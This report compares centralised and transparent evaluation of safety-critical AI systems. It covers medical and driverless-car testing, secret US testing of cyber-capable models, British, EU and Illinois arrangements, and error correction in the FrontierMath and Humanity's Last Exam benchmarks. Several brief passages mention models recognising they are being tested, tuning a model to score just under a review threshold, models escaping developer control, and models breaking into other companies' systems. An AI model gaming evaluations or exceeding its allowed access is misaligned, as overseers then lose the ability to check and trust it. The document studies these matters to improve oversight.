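# Centralised or transparent evaluation of safety-critical AI systems

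## Who does the testing, and who can see it

A safety-critical AI system is one whose failure could kill, injure or cause other large-scale harm. Examples include software that screens patients for disease and software that drives a car. The most capable general-purpose models, which the industry calls frontier AI, also count because people could use them to mount cyberattacks or make weapons. Before such a system goes into use, and often again afterwards, somebody has to evaluate whether it is safe enough for its purpose. The evaluation can rest on testing the system, checking the developer's claims about it, or both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the checking of claims "verification" and proposes audits that combine it with testing. The evaluator may be the developer, a private third party or a government body.

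Some people favour having a single authoritative evaluator test safety-critical AI systems and keep its methods and results confidential. Others favour several evaluators whose work anyone can check.

### What an evaluation consists of

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports a test of an AI that checks photographs of the eye for retinal damage caused by diabetes. The investigators enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ordinary primary care clinics, none with a history of such damage. A specialist reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the investigators compared the AI's answers with those grades. They had decided in advance that the AI had to detect more than 85% of the patients with the damage and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it.

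The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles in June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A manufacturer must have its safety management audited, run credible tests, present structured evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report how the system performs on the road, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Because no single score decides whether a driverless car is safe enough, evaluators largely judge the manufacturer's argument that it is.

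Safety engineers call such an argument an assurance case, and they have long experience of how it fails. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe the usual procedure for systems such as aircraft flight controls. Engineers describe the environment, list the hazards, write safety requirements to address each one, then check that the finished system meets those requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute accidents of modern aircraft to flawed requirements, and none to that final check. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, nobody had dealt with the danger of one faulty sensor. An evaluator can therefore run every test correctly while testing against the wrong requirements.

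Frontier AI makes this harder, since a general model has no fixed use and so no fixed list of hazards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, describes the routine for one common kind of test in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The evaluator first decides why it is testing and what it will measure, such as a model's skill at cyberattacks. It picks a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks, and writes down how it will ask the questions and score the answers. Then it tries different prompts and settings, because a model that fails under default settings may succeed under better ones. After some small trial runs, it does the full run and reads the logs for bugs, for shortcuts such as looking up the answers online, and for signs that the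 model recognised the test. Someone must still decide how high a score is too dangerous.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false pass occurs when an evaluator judges an unsafe system safe, and a false alarm when it judges a safe system unsafe. These errors are distinct from the AI's own. The eye-screening system missed some patients, and its evaluators had decided beforehand how many misses they would accept. The trial would have produced a false pass if it measured a detection rate above 85% when the true rate was below that. Chance alone could have caused this, because only 198 participants had the disease and the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the data) ran from 81.8% to 91.2%.

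The harm from a false pass falls on patients, passengers and bystanders, who had no part in the decision, and it may be permanent. A false alarm delays the developer and reduces its sales. It also deprives the public of whatever good the system would have done, such as detecting disease in diabetics who never see a specialist.

How strict an evaluator should be depends on how it weighs the harm of a false pass against the harm of a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the system is unsafe, *P* the harm from a false pass and *A* the harm from a false alarm. Approval does less expected harm than refusal when *pP* < (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently when *p* < *A*/(*A* + *P*). If a false pass does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the evaluator should approve only when the chance that the system is unsafe is below 1%. If the harms are equal, it should approve whenever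 that chance is below 50%. Two evaluators can therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same results without either making a technical mistake.

Developers are also more likely to expose false alarms than false passes. A developer will contest a false alarm because it knows its own system and is losing money. It has little reason to look for a false pass that benefits it, so the error stays hidden until someone else finds it or there is an accident.

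### One evaluator or several, closed or open

Arguments about evaluation often treat who does the testing and who can see it as a single choice. Evaluation is centralised when only one body's verdict counts, and plural when several bodies test the same system independently. It is opaque when the evaluator withholds its criteria, methods, results or reasons from outsiders, and transparent when outsiders can see and check them. Centralised and plural evaluation each exist in both opaque and transparent forms.

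| | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | US classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities | Face recognition tests by NIST, the US standards agency |
| Plural | Private evaluators under confidential contracts with AI developers | Public benchmarks that anyone can run |

The classified tests come from an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which leaves the decision on each model to the director of the National Security Agency. Brundage and colleagues report that the public rarely sees the terms of the private evaluators' contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work.

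Reformers can change who does the testing without changing who can see it, or the reverse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres assess models for the US programme alongside the agencies. That would add evaluators without opening the classified benchmark to the public.

Transparency itself comes in pieces. NIST publishes the scores of named face recognition algorithms while keeping test photographs to itself. An evaluator can open or close each of these layers separately:

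- Criteria and thresholds: what the evaluator measures and how good is good enough, like the 85% in the eye trial.
- Method and code: the protocol, the prompts, the scoring program and the instructions to any human or AI judge.
- Test questions. In a sealed test the evaluator withholds them from developers and the public, whether or not it publishes the results. The usual reason is contamination, in which questions or answers enter a model's training data and its score then overstates its ability.
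- Access to the model. An outsider may get only the public product, or may also get a version without safeguards, the model's internals and records of its training. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to that of an employee.
- Raw results: the individual answers and logs behind an average score, failed runs included.
- The verdict, which may be a pass, a fail or a level of risk.
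- The reasons that lead from the results to the verdict.
- The evaluator's terms of access and funding. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, want every report to state who the evaluators are, how they were chosen, who paid them and what access they had. Editorial control belongs here too: the power of the evaluated company, or of a government, to approve, change or block what the evaluator publishes.

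Each layer can also be open to some people and closed to others. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's AI safety institute, distinguishes between the general public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts the contents of biological safety tests into three similar tiers in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

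Both guides would publish a test's purpose, general method and limitations, and withhold hazardous data and working attacks. ISED makes openness the default and expects evaluators to have a reason for withholding anything, whereas the Frontier Model Forum would share information more widely only where there is high confidence that no harm will follow. This difference matters in doubtful cases, such as the techniques an evaluator uses to raise a model's performance before testing it. The Forum keeps these within trusted networks, but concedes that many experts would publish them.

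### The case for each side

Supporters of a single confidential evaluator can argue that one body with one protocol holds every developer to the same standard and prevents developers from shopping around for a lenient judge. Confidentiality helps keep test questions out of training data, which ISED acknowledges is difficult for anything public. It also contains information hazards, meaning true information whose publication could help someone cause harm, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. Developers may also be more candid. In comments collected by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, for *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the software trade group BSA warned that requiring companies to publish their internal assessments would make those assessments less thorough. Having a single evaluator also makes it clear who is responsible for approving a system that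 later fails. Finally, secrecy is easier to reverse than publication, because an evaluator can release withheld material later but cannot recall it once published.

Advocates of openness point out that evaluators choose poor questions, write faulty code and misread results, and that outsiders who can see the work can find these errors. The Federation of American Scientists criticises the US programme because one agency both sets the standard and rules on it, with no outside experts placed to catch a mistake. Openness can also expose bias and capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve the companies it tests or the officials who appoint it. In a talk that Stanford HAI summarised in *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, warned of biased evaluations where companies write their own tests and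 grade themselves. With several evaluators, anyone who wanted a false verdict to stand unchallenged would have to win over all of them. Published methods also give the public grounds to believe or doubt a verdict, when they would otherwise have to take the evaluator's word for it. NTIA considers disclosure of an audit's scope and method critical to its credibility.

Most of these arguments support only part of the case for centralised or transparent evaluation. Consistency and clear responsibility are reasons to have one evaluator, but neither requires secrecy. Contamination and information hazards are reasons to keep some material secret, chiefly the test questions and some of the results. They favour fewer evaluators only because each additional one who holds a secret could leak it. Similarly, publishing a method lets outsiders correct it even if only one evaluator's verdict is official.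 Brundage and colleagues take an intermediate position. They argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier AI, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They would give independent auditors deep access to non-public information and have them publish their conclusions, with redactions where necessary.

### What would show who is right

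Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Much of the rest turns on outcomes that people could in principle observe:

- how often each arrangement produces false passes and false alarms;
- the error lifetime, which is the time between the introduction of a mistake in an evaluation and its correction;
- between-evaluator variation, the spread in results when different evaluators test the same system;
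- how far scores on public questions exceed scores on comparable sealed ones;
- whether published details have helped anyone cause harm, and whether the prospect of publication makes developers disclose less;
- whether public trust rises and falls with the evaluator's actual record.

False passes are much easier to measure than false alarms, because an accident or a later test can reveal them. A false alarm may never be discovered, since a system that fails its evaluation seldom goes into use, where it could prove safe. Error lifetimes cover only the mistakes that somebody has found. This favours a closed evaluator, which may have few known errors, however many it has made, because outsiders can't check its work.

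## How frontier AI models are tested in 2026

Frontier AI developers first test their own models and describe the results in documents called system cards. Government bodies then test some of the models, mostly by agreement with the developer. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, the government has kept almost everything about its main testing programme secret, including its definition of the models that qualify. Britain, the European Union and Illinois have each made different parts of the process public.

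### The US order, step by step

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it is about defending government computers, but one section covers AI models that are unusually good at hacking. According to the Federal Register, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to set up the following process.

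1. The agencies build a classified benchmarking process to measure how capable a model is at cyber operations. They also set the threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". They share their assessments with AI developers and researchers where they consider it appropriate.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a given model crosses the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Developers can ask for this decision while a model is still in development.
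3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These organisations get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
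5. The developer releases the model. Nothing in this section of the order authorises the government to require a licence, permit or clearance first.

Meeting the threshold means that a model is capable, not that it is unsafe. The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release, and no rule for what happens if officials find something alarming during the 30 days. It also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tends to escape its developer's control, would be covered only if it were also good at hacking.

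The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies three further gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria for a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Outsiders don't know the criteria, so they cannot judge how serious the second gap is.

It is also debatable how voluntary the scheme is. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration did this through export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models, and it also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A developer deciding whether to join therefore knows that the government has other ways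 to stop a release. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, with no legislation behind it. If Allen is right, the framework's secret terms are a regulator's rules, and the case for publishing them is stronger than it would be for a partnership that developers can decline.

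### The testing centre stops publishing

The US government already had a unit that tested frontier models. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its remit is therefore wider than the order's.

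These agreements were never very open. The Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about the tests. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. But CAISI did publish some of its assessments.

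The week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was among those officials, and the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some in the administration thought the order was handing CAISI's existing work to a new group.

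The pause had at least one exception. On 17 July, NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI judged the model's cyber capabilities to be on par with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop working attacks. They also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models CAISI used for comparison. The full assessment includes appendices on its evaluations and method.

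CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is useful evidence about how much an evaluator can safely publish. CAISI described how good the model was at hacking and where its safeguards were weak, without publishing an attack. This evidence applies less directly to an unreleased American model, because anyone could already download GLM-5.2 and probe it, so the report gave attackers little new information. Attackers could learn from a report on a model still under review what to expect before defenders had prepared.

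By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In August, members of Congress had begun asking why. Officials at the centre now report informally to a White House office, according to the same article. The centre still has a role in the new framework, as Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) notes, but outsiders do not know how its findings affect the NSA director's decisions.

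### The framework and the lawsuit

On 3 August a White House official announced that the government's voluntary AI safety tests were final. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. On 4 August Axios reported that the administration would not release the framework to the public.

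Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices to enforce the request. In its complaint, it described a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

The first records arrived within two weeks, but officials had blacked out nearly all the text on their 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the government's legal authority for it, the identity of the trusted partners, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for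 information about software vulnerabilities.

The two sides had reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. In a letter of 30 October the government withheld all 30 records that it had found, 60 pages in total, and maintained that it could not release even parts of them. It had to supply an index describing each record and the grounds for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the details:

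- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and legal privilege, which here covers presidential communications, internal deliberation and lawyers' advice.
- For its legal authority, the government points to a draft executive order from May. It withholds the draft on grounds of privilege alone.
- The other 28 records are messages that tell AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model before its release. The government cites national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality, because it derived the names from confidential customer lists.

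The index contained no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the government's grounds.

The index reveals that officials were already clearing organisations to use a covered model five weeks before the date on the framework, since the messages about trusted partners run from 25 June to 17 September. Officials must have used earlier criteria or decided case by case. The index also separates the reasons for withholding records, which public debate tends to merge. The government does not cite national security as a reason for withholding the record of its legal authority.

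### The argument over secrecy

The best reason for secrecy is that publishing the tests would make them easier to evade. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. An adversary who had the test tasks could concentrate on attacks the tasks don't cover. A developer that knew the exact threshold might also adjust a model to score just below it and avoid the review.

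Officials can also make a reasonable case for hiding the partners' names, because an organisation that holds an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities is an attractive target. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar worry about federal systems, which will now accumulate sensitive model details and threat data. The scheme also relies on developers coming forward, so the government has to protect what they hand over. A company might stay away if it expected its model's weaknesses to be made public.

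The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that evaluators should not publish anything that would help an attacker, but it would deal with that danger through specific restrictions. It sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Its main argument is that a second opinion reassures people only if they know who gave it, on what basis and with what result. When nobody outside can see the criteria, an approval may look like a favour to a well-connected company and a refusal like a punishment. The government can't easily disprove either suspicion, even if its decisions are sound. Cato also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage if the government had approved its model.

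Hickok compares the order with how the US government handles medicines, vehicles and environmental permits, where agencies use some combination of published criteria, public comment, and records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor. A developer's staff may not learn how their model performed unless they hold security clearances, and smaller companies cannot tell whether the NSA treats all developers alike. Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. In June, Hickok warned that freedom-of-information requests would not produce the criteria or the results, and so far they have not.

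More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter urging the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption and "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency". Jake Taylor, who set up the testing centre at NIST, wants developers and governments to check powerful systems repeatedly against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) warns that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to check them.

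The two sides differ more in tone than in substance. Hardly anyone wants the government to publish its test tasks. Critics have the better case on publishing a definition and a statement of legal authority, because the government has not publicly given a specific explanation of how either would help an attacker. The exact threshold is harder because developers might aim just below it, although the government could describe in general terms what a covered model can do without giving the score. The results for American models are the most contested. The government's case for withholding them would be stronger if some information of the same kind were not already public through Britain's testing institute.

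### Britain's institute

Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. Transformer, which includes a temporary loan in CAISI's budget, puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. ABC News excludes the loan and puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's.

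The public sees some of AISI's results because developers publish them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none from CAISI. Transformer takes this as a sign that AISI has been better at finding weaknesses. The evidence is suggestive at most, because CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately and developers have no duty to credit every tester in their system cards. The cards do show that a government evaluator can let some of its findings on an American model become public without losing the developer's trust.

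Because the developer controls the system card, readers see only the findings it chose to include, in its own words, and cannot tell what it left out. AISI partly makes up for this by publishing its own research and giving away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. Other researchers can therefore examine some of its methods even when they cannot see the results for a particular model.

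Transformer also reports that AISI has more influence in its government than CAISI has in its own. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the administration restricted it, and its findings apparently had little influence on the decision, which several senior officials and business leaders were fighting over. An evaluator may do good work without affecting the decision, and nobody outside can tell whether this has happened when both the findings and the reasons for the decision are secret.

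### The European Union and Illinois

The EU's arrangement is based on a law, the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since an efficient developer might build a dangerous model with less. But the threshold is public, so anyone can criticise it, which is impossible with the American threshold.

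Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way of meeting these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules.

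Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code sends the AI Office a report with its assessment of the risks, its evaluation results and its reasons for considering those risks acceptable. It must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations have the skills and equipment to test a frontier model.

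The AI Office therefore sees the developer's reasoning as well as its scores, and a separate evaluator has usually tested the model. The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercially sensitive information. A regulator with full access can catch errors that the public never hears about, but outsiders have to trust it to check for them.

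Illinois puts more weight on publication. Under a state bill, SB 315, audits of frontier developers begin in 2028, with published summaries. Outsiders could use a summary to compare an auditor's conclusions with later events, but they could not repeat the audit from the summary alone. Developers will probably release and replace several generations of models before the first audit.

### Proposals for something different

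Several proposals in Congress would strengthen CAISI, the American testing centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. It also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Writing the role into law would make it harder for an administration to sideline the centre, but would not by itself require the centre to publish anything.

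Part of the Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have CAISI license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier models. Every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Several organisations could then evaluate models, with a central body deciding which were competent to do so. According to Transformer, the draft has almost no chance of passing this Congress because most Democrats objected to how broadly it would have overridden state laws, but Obernolte and Trahan have tried to pass parts of it separately. The Congressional Research Service also lists a bill that would end the reliance on voluntary agreements by requiring evaluations of certain AI models before deployment.

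The proposed FRONTIER Act is another attempt to settle the matter by legislation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has instead proposed an industry standards body. It could hold every company to the same standard without leaving the decision to an intelligence agency, and it could probably hire technical staff more easily than a government can. But if the companies being tested also funded and ran it, outsiders would have little reason to believe its verdicts without seeing its criteria and results.

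### Who can see what

The table covers the arrangements above apart from the proposals, whose rules on disclosure could change before anyone adopts them.

| Arrangement | Open to the public | Open only to selected parties |
|---|---|---|
| US framework under Executive Order 14409 | The order itself, and the index describing the withheld records | Criteria, threshold and tests: government officials, who may share assessments with developers and researchers. Unreleased models: the government and trusted partners |
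| CAISSI's own evaluations | Past reports, including the July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 with its method | Newer results: the centre and other agencies, with feedback to developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Findings that developers include in system cards, the institute's published research, and its testing software | Full results on a model: the institute and the developer |
| EU Code of Practice | The threshold, the Code's requirements, and summaries of developers' frameworks and model reports where necessary | Full model reports, with results and reasons: the AI Office. Access to the model for testing: external evaluators |
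| Illinois SB 315 | Summaries of audits, from 2028 | Full audit findings: the auditor and the developer |

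## How mistakes in a test are found and corrected

An evaluation can go wrong because the answer key contains an error, a question has two reasonable readings, the scoring program rejects correct answers, or the patients in a validation study differ from those at another hospital. A fair amount of evidence now exists on how well outsiders and an evaluator's own staff catch such mistakes. Most of it comes from medicine and from tests of what AI models know.

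### Five steps to a correction

A mistake lasts until five things have happened:

1. Somebody looks at the faulty part: a question, an answer, the scoring code or the data behind a verdict.
2. That person notices that something is wrong.
3. They prove it. This often takes more than the question alone, such as the official solution, the log of a model's answers or a new set of patients.
4. They get a hearing from whoever owns the test.
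5. The owner changes the test, rescores the systems that took it and tells the people who relied on the old scores.

Openness helps outsiders most in finding and proving mistakes, because they cannot check what an evaluator withholds. It also makes the test's owner more likely to listen, because a published proof is harder to ignore than a private email. Anyone can publish a corrected copy of a public test, but only its owner has the authority to withdraw the original.

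An evaluator can also complete all five steps in private if it pays people to look for mistakes and doesn't punish them for reporting what they find. It is unclear how often this happens.

### How many people have to look

The basic argument for letting many people see a test is that a flaw is more likely to be noticed when more people look for it. Suppose each reader has a chance *p* of noticing a particular flaw, and *n* people read the test independently. They all miss the flaw with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.02, five readers find the flaw about 10% of the time and 200 readers find it about 98% of the time.

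A closed evaluator can also do well under the same formula. Suppose it pays five specialists to work through each problem in full, and each specialist has a 50% chance of finding the flaw. Together they find it about 97% of the time, nearly as often as the 200 casual readers.

The formula also assumes that *n* people read the test, which publication does not guarantee. If only 20 of 200 qualified people read it, a *p* of 0.02 gives a 33% chance of detection instead of 98%. The research group Epoch AI owns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and keeps all but a few samples private. In early 2025 a former olympiad medallist looked at the first public sample and saw within five minutes that it contained a nonsensical formula. The sample had been public for four months, and apparently nobody had reported the mistake, according to the medallist's essay, *Don't over-update on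 FrontierMath results*. The problem's author agreed that it was a mistake, and Epoch fixed it.

People who check a test for mistakes may not check thoroughly enough. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-up of Omni-MATH, a public set of 4,428 olympiad problems. A mathematician went through the whole set twice, checking that each problem was solvable and gradable, and the team edited 647 problems. Two mathematicians later examined 100 cases in which two automated graders disagreed about a model's answer. In 14 of these cases, they found further mistakes in the test itself. Eleven were wrong or incomplete reference answers, which the clean-up had not set out to check, and three were badly posed problems. The ambiguity in those three became clear only when somebody tried to solve them, so a person who only reads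 a hard problem may have almost no chance of noticing such a flaw.

The readers' chances must also be independent. If each reader has a 4% chance of noticing half of the flaws and no chance of noticing the other half, because the evidence is in unpublished scoring logs, the average *p* is still 0.02. But 200 readers would find only about half of the flaws, and 2,000 would do no better. Beyond a certain point, adding readers with different access or knowledge helps more than adding more of the same kind.

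### FrontierMath, a sealed test

Epoch commissioned FrontierMath's problems from mathematicians and launched the test in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. Like many tests of dangerous knowledge, FrontierMath has fixed questions, an answer key and automatic scoring, though it is not itself a safety test.

Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor's blog, reports an early estimate that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems needed correction. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the group's estimate at release as 7%. By the time of that article, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and it used 10% as a conservative figure.

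In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. People then reviewed the problems, and Epoch released the results on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, addressing errors in 42% of the test. Epoch removed 7 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier and 5 of the other 300.

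Some of the 42% may have been minor defects that the earlier estimates did not count. But even the share that the AI-assisted review flagged as fatal was more than three times Epoch's conservative figure. The 2% figure was particularly misleading because it counted only known errors, and very few people were able to find any.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcement, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly similar. The similar ranking is reassuring for a customer choosing between models, but a safety evaluator usually needs to know whether a model has crossed a threshold. A wrong answer key makes a capable model look incapable, so in a test of dangerous abilities the evaluator becomes more likely to pass a model that should fail.

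OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. In the top tier, it has 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI holds out the other 20, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing this arrangement until about the time OpenAI launched o3, and Epoch has since called its lack of transparency a mistake. OpenAI's access put it in a better position than any other developer to spot faulty answers, but it had a commercial reason to report only those that lowered its own models' scores.

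In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, also wondered whether keeping the problems private was worth the effort of explaining scores that the public could not interpret. Glazer suggested instead collecting perhaps 30 new problems, testing every model on them immediately, and then publishing them. Readers could then find the mistakes while the scores were still recent.

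### Humanity's Last Exam, a public test

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, and the organisers keep a separate private set to detect models that have merely learned the public questions.

The way the organisers collected questions probably let many mistakes in. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they offered $500,000 in prizes and first screened out questions that leading models could answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the roughly 13,000 questions that the models were marked as getting wrong went to human reviewers. But a question with a wrong answer key could pass this screen because a model's correct answer would be marked wrong. If 3% of the attempts had wrong keys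 and all of them passed, they would make up 16% of the questions sent to reviewers. The reviewers had graduate degrees, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

To find errors before releasing Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers had students from leading US universities solve two samples of 200 questions. Between the two rounds, they removed or revised questions with similar faults. After release, they ran a bug bounty inviting the public to report errors. It closed on 21 March 2025, and the organisers settled the final set on 3 April, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. They estimated that experts would still disagree with 15.4% of the public answers.

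Outsiders soon reported a higher figure for some subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, noticed errors when it tried its agent on the biology and chemistry questions, as *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* recounts. In July 2025, six months after the launch, it reported that published research conflicted with the answers to 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the text-only questions in those subjects. It had used both human and AI review, and it released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

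The organisers replied that the count depends on who reviews the questions. In a follow-up on biology, chemistry and health questions, they found disagreement on about 18% when several experts reviewed each question, and on 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag it. Phan and colleagues note that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. More readers also produce more mistaken complaints, and somebody has to decide which complaints are right, which the detection formula leaves out.

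In early 2026 a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published a corrected version of the whole test, described in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts reviewed each question, the team ran several AI models on it up to eight times, and the team's own experts then decided whether it could stand. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, a final group of experts chose between them, and 1,143 repaired questions went into the new version. The team could not settle the other 689, so it released them with notes on what was uncertain and what kind of specialist might resolve it.

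One of the repaired questions concerned a technique in which one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The official answer was "less than always", on the grounds that computer hardware introduces tiny numerical differences. The correct theoretical answer is "always", so the original key penalised any tested model that understood the method.

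The table gives the percentage of text-only questions answered correctly before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only those questions whose wording or answer the team changed.

| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 48 | 19 | 49 |
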